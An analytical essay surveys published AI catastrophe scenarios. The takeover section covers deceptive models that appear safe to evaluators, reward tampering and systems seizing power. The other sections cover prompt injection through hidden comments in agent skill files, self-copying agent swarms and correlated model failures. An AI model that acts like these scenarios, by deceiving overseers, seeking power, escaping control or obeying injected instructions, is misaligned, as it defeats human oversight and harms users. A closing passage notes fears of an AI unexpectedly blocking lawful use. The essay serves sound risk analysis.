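Premise 2 fails if developers could build APS systems but most valuable work does not need them. This possibility accounts for most of Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about the premise. It looks less likely now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out tasks in unfamiliar software, like the one that set up its own web server to track down a scroll bar. Carlsmith also points out that training a model on internet text makes it hard to keep the model ignorant of its strategic situation.

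Premise 3 could still hold if the system understood somewhat less. A dangerous system might look attractive because it pretends to share its developers' aims, which requires a good idea of what they are checking. But developers may also deploy a system whose aims they doubt, because it is profitable or because they are competing with someone less careful.

A system that understood money and computers but misjudged people could still make premise 4 true, for instance by stealing on an enormous scale. It would have more trouble making premise 5 true, because people would discover the thefts and respond with recalls, new laws or bans that it had not foreseen. Carlsmith expects a good number of such "warning shots" before any very large failure, and notes that well-publicised accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Premise 6 does not depend on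 the system's understanding, since it is about the value of the future that people would lose.

The system therefore needs to understand what people will notice and how they will react. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares its own claims with Carlsmith's, lists a different precondition, situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. That knowledge would let a system behave well only while developers were testing it, but would not be enough to hold power against opposition.

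Carlsmith leaves out disasters in which the system seeks no power, reasoning that such a system can do only as much damage as its existing powers allow and will not resist when people step in. That is reassuring if the system's powers are modest and people notice the problem in time.

### The 2022 review of threat models

*Threat Model Literature Review*, published by safety researchers at Google DeepMind in late 2022, covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. It sorts them by technical cause and by path to harm. The technical causes are specification gaming, in which training feedback rewards something that a competent, well-motivated system would not have done, and goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that followed the wrong bot. The path to harm is either a misaligned system that seeks power or a set of interacting systems that people depend on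 and cannot easily stop.

Eight of the ten accounts end in power-seeking, and five of those eight involve both technical causes. The two exceptions are Andrew Critch's story of automated companies that outgrow human control and the first half of Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". The team picked popular writings about misaligned systems in which the main source of danger was technical, so a story about a trusted machine that did not understand its job would not have qualified. The count is therefore not evidence that takeover is the most likely disaster.

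Ajeya Cotra's scenario gives the most detail about what the system has to understand. A company trains one model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks, using human ratings as feedback. Cotra assumes that companies are racing, that this method can produce a model able to advance science, and that the company takes only basic precautions. Alex learns to plan creatively towards long-term goals. It also learns that it is a machine-learning model, how its developers train it, and what its human evaluators are like. It can then earn higher ratings by appearing safe than by being safe. The company deploys many copies of Alex to do research, people's control over them weakens, and the copies seize power. Alex might want reward itself or something else that it picked up in training. Either goal would lead it to seize power, because people could interfere with both.

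Richard Ngo gives a reason to expect such goals. Training across many tasks strengthens whatever behavior works in most of them, including honesty and obedience but also sounding persuasive and acquiring resources. People can train away the bad habits they can see, but a model that understands how people check its work can hide those habits.

Several kinds of model would behave identically during training, and Evan Hubinger asks which kind training is most likely to produce. He compares them to Christians. One has the right values built in, as Jesus did. Another, like Martin Luther, studies the text closely in order to follow it. A third, like Blaise Pascal, behaves well to avoid hell. Hubinger expects the Pascal type, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, whereas the Jesus type needs an accurate copy of the developers' goal and the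 Luther type needs an accurate pointer to it. The reviewers found the mechanism specific but not very rigorous, and were unsure how training would turn a model's rough aims into long-term ones.

Michael Cohen and colleagues describe a system that needs less insight into people. Suppose an agent earns reward for keeping a room at a set temperature and learns its reward from a thermometer. Everything it has seen fits two hypotheses, that the reward depends on the room's temperature or that it depends on the thermometer's reading. A sufficiently advanced agent would test both, find that the reward depends on the reading, and tamper with the thermometer. The argument that this leads to catastrophe assumes that the agent plans over the long term and can beat people who try to stop it. The reviewers thought this part of the argument was too brief.

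The team also agreed on its own scenario for how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. In that scenario, developers scale up language models and refine them with human feedback, without needing many more fundamental innovations. The refinement produces a system that plans towards an unintended goal and seeks power. Developers do not catch it because it deceives them, and society responds too weakly to the warnings. The team considered Cotra's account the closest match. The scenario reflects one group's view shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and it does not include an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is.

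### *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Two widely read works from 2025 present these arguments as stories. One is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which is also one of two forecasting scenarios included in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025). In *AI 2027*, an invented company called OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its models to speed up its own research. Each generation helps build the next, until a model called Agent-4 far outperforms the company's human researchers. Training has left Agent-4 with aims that OpenBrain did not intend, and it designs its successor to serve those aims.

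The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on despite evidence against Agent-4 because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of people stays in charge.

The authors later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year, with their median estimates somewhat later, and during 2025 they moved their forecasts later still. A later date does not change which capabilities and goals the scenario requires. A slower pace would matter more, because Carlsmith's warning shots are useful only if people have time to respond.

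Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the outcome barely depends on such details. They say developers cannot choose what a system ends up wanting, because its goals come from training. A system much more intelligent than humanity would probably want something strange, and it could harm people without hating them, because they would be in its way or made of useful material. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer, but only as an illustration, since Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict how a superior opponent will win.

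Soares set out part of this case in 2022, and the DeepMind reviewers examined it. He expects that a system will eventually become good enough at fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less on its own. He also expects the methods that kept weaker systems in line to stop working at the same time, because being effective has a general structure that doesn't determine what goals the ability serves. He supports this with the same comparison to evolution that underlies MIRI's contraception example.

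The reviewers objected that developers would be trying to make the goal carry over, whereas evolution was not. They also noted that Soares gives little direct argument that abilities will generalise further than good aims. The book's confident prediction that everyone would die depends heavily on that claim and on the assumption that people would get no useful practice on weaker systems.

### Does wide competence bring goals with it?

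All of these power-seeking scenarios need a system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the 2022 review, regards misaligned power-seeking as her central threat model and puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10 per cent over 15 years. But in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she said goal-directedness was one of her key uncertainties.

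If competence means success at some goal, then every competent system has a goal by definition, but this gives us no reason to expect the system to resist being switched off. For example, a developer could train a chess program to play superbly for a win on Mondays and for a loss on Tuesdays. We could call "winning on Mondays and losing on Tuesdays" its goal, but that would only redescribe how it plays.

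Carlsmith's argument starts from the work people want done. Launching a product or running an experiment brings surprises, often with little room for trial and error. A good way to handle them is agentic planning, which means predicting where each possible action would lead and choosing the one with the best result. Even if a task does not require planning, training one general planner and adapting it to each task may be the most efficient way to automate thousands of them.

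Planning could also appear without anyone intending it. Shah's contribution to the 2022 review compares training to a search that makes small random changes to a network and keeps those that improve its score. On hard enough tasks, the search will tend to keep changes that make the network behave as if it were weighing consequences, because doing so raises the score. The reviewers wanted more argument for this step.

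There are good reasons to doubt that competence requires goals. Carlsmith thinks people have been bad at predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task, because they look at how humans do it. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with little of the broad understanding that driving seemed to require. Developers can also divide a job between tools. They might replace a chief executive with four systems, none of them trying to raise earnings: one to propose plans, one to forecast the earnings from each, one to predict whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and one to break the plan into tasks.

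The combined system is still trying to raise earnings, however, so dividing the job does not remove the goal. Dividing it lets people do some of the steps themselves, such as judging whether a plan is ethical. Carlsmith expects competition to pressure companies to automate those steps too, because people would slow the system down.

A system can therefore be competent at many short tasks without having goals. Competence at long tasks full of obstacles comes much closer to implying goals, because the system has to keep adjusting its actions to reach a result. But a takeover needs a particular kind of goal, which in Shah's version must be unintended and "resource-unbounded", meaning that the system could do much better at it with far more resources. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is resource-unbounded, but "find this scroll bar" is not.

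Shah compares three plans that a paperclip-maximising system might consider. Printing gibberish forever would yield no extra paperclips. Ordering a million paperclips with the designer's money would yield a million, after which the designer would switch the system off. Obeying people while secretly looking for a way to copy itself to other computers would eventually yield an astronomical number. To choose the last plan, the system only needs to be able to think of it and predict the result; it doesn't need to want power for its own sake. A system whose goals ended with each task would have much less reason to choose such a plan, however capable it was.

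### How far ahead of people must the system be?

Soares's 2022 account and the book need a system far beyond any human, since one system has to overcome everyone else. Carlsmith sets a lower threshold. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and he counts the combined effect of many systems. He admits that some systems above it would not be very threatening, even together, and says he has never come across a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

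Running many copies of an AI system can make up for the limited ability of each one. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and the copies may share information and coordinate better than human groups do. A hundred thousand copies of a good hacker, working day and night towards the same goal, would be a formidable organisation even if none of them had an idea beyond the reach of a human expert. Cotra's scenario and *AI 2027* both use copies in this way. But in both, the copies do research that produces more advanced technology or stronger AI, so the danger starts with a system of roughly human ability, though that system need not be what finally defeats people.

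People have more chances to stop an army of human-level copies than to stop one vastly superior system. Almost all the useful work against the superior system has to happen before anyone switches it on, while the copies need computers and access that people control and may take years to grant. The copies also share the same weights, so engineers who catch one scheming learn something about all of them. But the shared weights make the scenario dangerous too, because a single flaw in training gives every copy the same unwanted goal, leaving no honest copies to report the others.

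| Scenario | Ability needed | Goal needed | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power; able to predict what power would achieve | Any unintended goal that power would serve | Useful work does not need such systems, training removes power-seeking, or people respond to early failures |
| Cotra | Creative long-term planning by many copies; a good model of its human evaluators | Reward, or another goal picked up in training | Developers take more than basic precautions, or detect the deception |
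| Shah's program search | Enough foresight to find and rank plans that gain resources | An unintended goal that far more resources would serve | Training produces no such planning, or only limited goals |
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning; able to test where its reward comes from and defeat people who interfere | Reward as its sensor reports it | The system does not aim at reward, or people can still protect the sensor |
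| *AI 2027* | Many copies that automate AI research, then systems far beyond humans | Aims that training left by accident and that successors inherit | The company slows down and uses models whose reasoning people can read |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Far beyond humanity at almost everything | Almost any goal that does not include human welfare | Nobody builds it, or good aims carry over as ability grows |

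## Which published scenarios need only a system that does not understand what it does?

Carlsmith leaves out disasters in which the system seeks no power, but other writers have described several. In their scenarios, people give AI systems control over building designs, office computers or missile warnings because the systems seem good enough. The harm comes from something the systems do not understand, and it ranges from mouldy flats to nuclear war. In several cases it falls well short of a catastrophe.

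### Mediocre AI in place of experts

The fullest account of such a scenario is a short story written in 2025. In it, a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99 per cent of the architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. A property developer asks the chatbot for an art deco block of flats, looks around an almost photorealistic model of the result and sends the plans to the builders.

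The chatbot only fills in a form listing the rooms, the windows and the floor materials. An older program with fixed rules then assembles a building from a library of ready-made parts. When a customer gets frustrated, low-paid workers in India secretly take over from the chatbot.

The finished building has no boiler room, and its basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes. The windows let in so much summer heat that cooling bills soar, and black mould spreads through the flats because the ventilation suits a drier climate. The system did not understand the site, the weather or the people who would live there, and it never told the developer that an idea was bad. He still makes a good profit because the design was so cheap, while the tenants are left with the building's problems.

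The story gets from there to the end of civilisation in five steps:

1. Investors have put so much money into AI that the companies need it to take over jobs before it can do them well.
2. Companies replace experts in medicine, teaching and many other fields. Most customers cannot judge the work, and those who can have nowhere else to go.
3. The companies dismiss complaints from experts as self-interest. Universities lose their funding and children learn from AI tutors, so fewer people acquire the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.
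4. The few remaining experts try to correct a growing stream of errors. Planes crash after 90 per cent of air traffic controllers lose their jobs, blackouts become frequent and household goods run short.
5. A Vastum employee in charge of military reform connects an AI warning system to the nuclear launch system. It mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a war.

Lack of understanding causes the harm in the second, fourth and fifth steps. In the fifth, the warning system has passed more than a million hours of simulated scenarios, and an AI code checker has declared it free of errors. The balloons are presumably unlike anything in the simulations, and no one is left with both the knowledge and the authority to question the alarm.

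The author thinks the story is very unlikely to come true. Many people already distrust technology companies, and a backlash would probably bring in regulation long before the planes started crashing, so the plot depends on an oligarchy strong enough to ignore the public. It also depends on one particular decision about nuclear weapons. Without that decision, society would become poorer, uglier and more dangerous. That would be a grave harm, but a slow and still reversible one.

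Even so, the author considers it more plausible than the usual stories of AI doom, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people. It could also be entirely friendly, since a helpful system that does a job badly can still get people killed, and its friendliness may make them less careful.

These are real advantages, but the story requires a great deal of human folly. A takeover can succeed because the system hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it. The failures of Vastum's systems are plain to anyone who lives in the flats or reads about the crashes, so people have to hide the cause, which they do in the story by blaming foreign saboteurs. They have to keep this up for years, across many industries, while the evidence against them grows.

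Smaller versions of the early steps have already happened. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States announced that it would replace staff with a chatbot. It advised people with eating disorders to lose weight and to measure their body fat with callipers, and the association soon withdrew it. A health-care algorithm used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the illness of black patients because they had received less care for the same conditions. This error was harder to notice than the chatbot's because the algorithm's output looked like any other list of patients.

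The story assumes that AI progress will be slow outside a few areas with plentiful training data, and its notes cite language models' poor results on olympiad mathematics in early 2025. This assumption has aged badly, since models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades. But the plot only requires people to overestimate AI's ability at a particular job, which can happen even while that ability is rising fast. For example, a hospital manager who reads that a model has proved a famous theorem may well conclude that it can run a ward.

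Vastum's system is worse than the architects from the first day, as an honest comparison would have shown, whereas Dennett's diagnostic system is more reliable than the doctors who defer to it.

### Agents that take instructions from strangers

Matthew Honnibal's essay *The Looming AI Clownpocalypse* (early 2026) is about computer security. AI Minor News' *Are AI Agents Leading Us to a 'Foolish Apocalypse'?* (2026), an AI-written summary of the essay, describes a security catastrophe caused by a series of foolish, avoidable mistakes and contrasts it with the existential threat of a superintelligence.

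The mistakes involve agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's files and online accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how quickly people adopted it after its release in November 2025, and warns that such tools blur the line between data and code. Ordinary software processes a document without following instructions written in it. A language model receives both its owner's request and the document as text, and has to work out which parts are instructions.

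Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Agents often load "skill" files, which explain how to do a task, and agents can read comments in these files that a web browser does not display. Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated the danger by putting hidden instructions in a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and getting it to the top of a marketplace. According to AI Minor News, the weakness then went unfixed for weeks.

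An owner gives an agent full access to a computer, the agent reads a file from a stranger, and it carries out an order in the file as though the owner had given it. Honnibal also argues that this could happen on a huge scale. Many weaknesses are safe at present because attacking them costs more than an attacker would gain. Once AI systems can develop the tools for an attack by themselves, the cost falls enough to make those weaknesses worth exploiting.

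An agent can also go wrong without a hidden instruction. Many websites now carry files that guide AI systems around the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On about one site in fifty, these files pointed to a code package or web address that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server from any machine that ran them. The first contact came within an hour. Whatever ran the package had relied on a reputable company's website, which would have been sensible if the company had owned the name.

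Several people expect such attacks to spread by themselves. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) pointed to an attacker who tampered with Cline, a coding tool, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone noticed. By July, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) described hidden instructions that could copy themselves between Word documents through Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

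Engineers disagree about where to fix the problem. Some want to fix the harness, because a model cannot give itself further powers if the harness does not let it save and run new programs. They are right, but a coding agent is not much use without that permission, so owners will keep granting it. Others would rather make the models harder to fool. That should help, although even clever people fall for confidence tricks, and an attacker can try thousands of variations on a model that does not remember the earlier attempts.

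The clownpocalypse scenario involves two kinds of AI system, and only the first is incompetent. It is an agent that obeys an order hidden in a comment because it misjudges where the order came from, and a more discerning agent would do less harm. The second system competently finds weaknesses and writes tools to exploit them for a person who intends harm. Better models would therefore strengthen both the defence and the attack, and the scenario gives no reason to expect the defence to gain more.

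The likely results are theft, leaked secrets and deleted files, which could be enormously expensive without being catastrophic. The vulnerable agents would cause a catastrophe only if they ran on computers that hospitals, waterworks or power companies cannot do without, and if the damage lasted longer than those services could manage with makeshift measures.

A related forecast goes further, imagining alien idiots in place of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used to describe powerful AI. AI systems have always done strange and harmful things, but have been too ineffective for many people to care. It predicts that as they become more effective, the same behaviour will do serious damage, particularly when the people who deploy them have little foresight and few safeguards. Some agents will be able to copy themselves across the internet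 and keep themselves running well before any AI can redesign itself to become more intelligent. A swarm of them, each pursuing an arbitrary goal and breaking into computers to do so, could overwhelm communications networks.

These agents are idiots only in their judgement, because copying themselves across the internet and breaking into computers takes considerable skill. An agent that was better at breaking in would do more harm, so part of this scenario is a catastrophe of competence. The scenario also weakens Carlsmith's reassurance that a system which does not seek power will not resist when people step in. A swarm with no goal of avoiding shutdown could still be very hard to remove if its copies spread faster than engineers can find them.

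### One model in many critical systems

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an earlier report from Stanford University, examines foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many jobs. It warns of "catastrophic robustness failures", a scenario that involves neither hype nor attackers. A model is robust if it keeps working on data unlike its training data, and models often are not. The report argues that the danger is greater for foundation models than for other kinds of AI, because organisations may build the same one into several critical functions, which could then all fail together. The failure could also reach the failsafes meant to catch it.

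Suppose a hospital uses one copy of a model to write prescriptions, a second to check them and a third to monitor patients for signs of an overdose. Each copy might read every label in its training data correctly, but a new supplier starts printing the strength of a drug in an unfamiliar format. The first copy misreads the label and prescribes ten times the right dose. The second makes the same mistake and approves the prescription. The third has a record of the dose but misreads it too, and attributes the patient's drowsiness to the illness.

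If each of the hospital's three systems fails on one case in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one case in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the three are copies that fail on exactly the same cases, they will fail together on one case in a hundred, so the second and third add no protection. Even if only a tenth of each system's failures come from a weakness that all three share, they will fail together on about one case in a thousand, a thousand times the independent rate. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

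The hospital could reduce the overlap by using models from different companies, although models that learned from similar data may still make some of the same errors. But when hospitals share a model, one hospital can warn the others when it discovers an error, and the developer can correct it for all of them. This helps when errors appear one at a time over several months, but not much when an unusual event, such as a new disease, affects every copy in the same week.

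The amount of harm would depend on which functions the copies ran. Three copies in one hospital could kill some of its patients, while copies that ran a whole country's hospitals, power supply and emergency services could kill far more.

The same part of the Stanford report describes a second danger, which comes from competence. Institutions might use models that nobody can interpret to maximise simple measures such as profit or national income, and so harm what those measures were supposed to represent. The report thus described dangers from both incompetence and competence years before researchers used those names.

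### Why the errors are not caught

All of these scenarios require people to give a system authority that it can't yet be trusted with. Vastum's customers do so because they want something cheap, the owners of agents because they want convenience, and the hospital because it has good evidence that its model works on the labels it has seen. In every case but one, the people could have withheld the authority, and the system would not have tried to get it by other means. The exception is the swarm of agents, which acquires access that nobody gave it.

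An error becomes widespread when many copies of a system make it. An architect who forgets the boiler room spoils one building, but a single program that designs most new buildings can leave it out of all of them. In the clownpocalypse scenario, the agents don't even need to run on the same model, because agents from different companies may all obey a hidden comment.

Whether the errors build up depends on whether anyone is checking. In a 2025 post on his weblog, Simon Willison discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. An organisation skips a safety rule and nothing bad happens, so it skips the rule again, until skipping it is part of the culture. Observers have partly blamed this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Willison worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously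 until it causes economic harm large enough to make headlines.

People who relax in this way are relying on too little evidence. An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 1,000 tasks without one. A manager who sees that clean record may decide that checking is a waste of money. If the company then gives the agent another 100,000 tasks, it should expect about ten serious errors and will have nobody to find them.

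The Stanford scenario can happen even in an organisation that never stops checking. The hospital checks every prescription, but the checker is another copy of the system that wrote it.

### How much attention these scenarios get

Writers on catastrophe have given this class much less attention than takeover. DeepMind's 2022 review and Chin's paper contain no clear example, though neither was a search for such cases. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) covers accidents more fully. It names malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and rogue AIs as four sources of catastrophe. The organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and the organisations that develop them, and they do not require a system with harmful aims.

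Work on AI risk in general covers unreliable systems much more. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, has one category for AI that pursues its own goals and another for "lack of capability or robustness". According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the fourth version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, for a total of more than 1,700 coded risks. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of actual harms and sorts them by the same scheme, lists 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness.

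A count like this shows that such failures are common, but not that they could be catastrophic, because the category covers both a chatbot's bad advice and the failure of a power grid. Accounts of takeover, by contrast, describe the worst outcome in detail but have few real cases to draw on.

The neglect is probably partly because the remedies look ordinary. A careful engineer or regulator would recommend most of the entries in the last column below for any unreliable machine.

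| Scenario | Authority needed | Missing understanding | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastum | Experts' jobs across the economy, and finally the nuclear warning system | The local conditions and human needs that experts take into account; what real missiles look like | Honest comparisons with experts, liability for bad work, a public backlash, or keeping AI out of the launch system |
| Clownpocalypse | Full access to owners' computers, files and accounts | Who gave an instruction, and whether a source deserves trust | Narrower permissions, checks on skills and packages before agents use them, and models that are harder to fool |
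| Alien idiots | Enough access and computing power to start copying themselves; they take the rest | What their actions do to everyone else | Containing agents before they can spread, and securing the computers they would break into |
| Catastrophic robustness failures | Several critical functions, together with their failsafes | How to handle data unlike the training data | Failsafes that do not share the model's weaknesses, and tests on unusual cases |
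| Dennett's clueless machines | Decisions that people no longer feel able to overrule | The limits of what the tool was designed to do | Users who know those limits and keep their own skills in practice |

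## Could a mistake alone cause a catastrophe?

The harm in the Vastum story builds up over years, and people could have stopped it at many points. A single error, or a short run of errors, might leave them no chance to stop it. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind nevertheless think such mistakes are much less likely to do severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and they left mistakes out of the rest of their plan for preventing such harm. Accidents with older and simpler machines suggest the researchers are right about most settings but wrong about a few, mainly military ones.

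### Why most mistakes stay small

One of DeepMind's arguments is that many dangerous places already have defences against people who want to do harm. A saboteur at a waterworks looks for the most damaging thing to do, whereas a confused program would do it only by chance, so defences that can stop the saboteur should also stop the program.

The other argument is that places where accidents are the main worry already take precautions against mistakes. The designers of a chemical plant assume that an operator will sometimes open the wrong valve, so they add interlocks that block dangerous combinations and relief valves that let out excess pressure. DeepMind's researchers expect such precautions to contain AI errors too, as long as people keep applying them. They also think a handful of actions taken without hostile intent could do severe harm in only a few settings.

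Their everyday example is an AI system that took a joke seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. That advice could hurt people only if they believed it, added the glue and ate the pizza. The researchers accept that an agent that acts on its own could do more harm because it removes some of those steps. They add that an agent that splits a job into many nested subtasks may lose track of the constraints on the whole job. They compare this to senior managers not taking low-level concerns seriously enough before the Challenger disaster.

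They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing research could invent something harmful, such as mirror life, without recognising the danger. Competition could also push people to use AI where the stakes are extreme, as in war, even though they know the risk.

The argument about saboteurs has a gap, because defences against attackers mostly keep outsiders out, and an AI agent that makes a mistake usually has permission to use the system it is in. Similarly, a bank vault doesn't stop a manager from wiring the bank's money to the wrong account. Some defences even create the danger, as when a government that fears a surprise attack prepares to fire back within minutes, which leaves it only minutes to find out that an alarm is false.

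The argument about precautions depends on how well they work in the most hazardous systems. Sociologists have disagreed about that since the 1980s.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so little radiation escaped.

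The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a general theory from this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties together make a system dangerous. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, in which effects spread too fast for anyone to stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff usually have time to fix a mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can learn most of what might go wrong.

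A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that the way the system works makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest or mislead the operators, as the light did. Perrow also argued that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set from above, and he doubted that any organisation could have both.

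A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered that some organisations do. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear power company, which all had far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, senior officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when the deck is busy, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. Crews train constantly, several people watch for the same error, and crew members earn praise for reporting their own errors.

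In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, although the record had seemed to support the Berkeley view because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. It was a false alarm, caused by someone running a test tape of a missile launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though there has been no accidental nuclear war, so something in the system also worked.

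The carrier crew's good habits depend on frequent practice, with errors that are usually small enough to learn from. Wiener observed, in discussing his push-button machine, that nobody can practise a nuclear war. The habits also depend on people knowing how their equipment tends to fail, and that knowledge goes out of date when an organisation replaces its AI model.

### What limited the harm in earlier accidents

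The machines in the following accidents followed fixed rules and were not AI systems in the modern sense. People had given them authority over something important.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board. Officers then checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. It did no harm because the sensors did not depend on the computer that had gone wrong, and because people had time to check them. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site.

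On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system gave a high-confidence alarm for one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report, but he caught the error because he had his own reasons to doubt the alarm.

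On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. Knight started using new software on the New York Stock Exchange that morning, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, a setting used by the new software switched on an obsolete program, which kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. It needed a rescue from investors within days.

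According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to all eight. Knight had no automatic limit to cut off its own orders. The damage stayed mostly within one company because the other side of each trade was a willing buyer or seller, and the rest of the market kept working.

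The flash crash of 6 May 2010 spread much further. An investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade a share index at a later date. Its target was 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as volume rose. High-speed traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume again. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

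The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission explained the crash this way, although American prosecutors later also blamed a trader near London who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. In both accounts, the crash ended after the Chicago futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by three o'clock. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades. The losses were small for such a wide failure because a simple program with a different job interrupted it, and because the exchanges could undo much of what had happened.

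Nobody could undo the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft had switched off the motors that MCAS controlled, with help from an off-duty pilot, and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not get a full account of this, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

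After that crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It sent pilots a reminder of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days. Hundreds of aircraft had the same flaw, but it could cause a crash only on a flight with a faulty sensor, so the crashes happened one at a time and people could prevent the rest.

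These cases support DeepMind's view in one respect, since none came near the scale of millions of deaths. They also show how much the consequences of a mistake depend on the setting. The NORAD error was trivial, and in an office it would have caused only minor embarrassment.

### Weapons

DeepMind's researchers make an exception for weapons, which in 2026 became the subject of a public fight over how far to trust AI. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In a public letter of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would not permit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

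One of his two objections is about competent AI and the other about incompetent AI. He objects to AI surveillance because it would work well, assembling scattered and individually harmless data into a complete picture of someone's life, and to fully autonomous weapons because today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He still supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to help make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

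Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a contract letting it use the models "for any lawful purpose". Pentagon under-secretary Emil Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military himself. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official gave the more practical reason that the two forbidden uses had unclear boundaries, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate case by case or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something.

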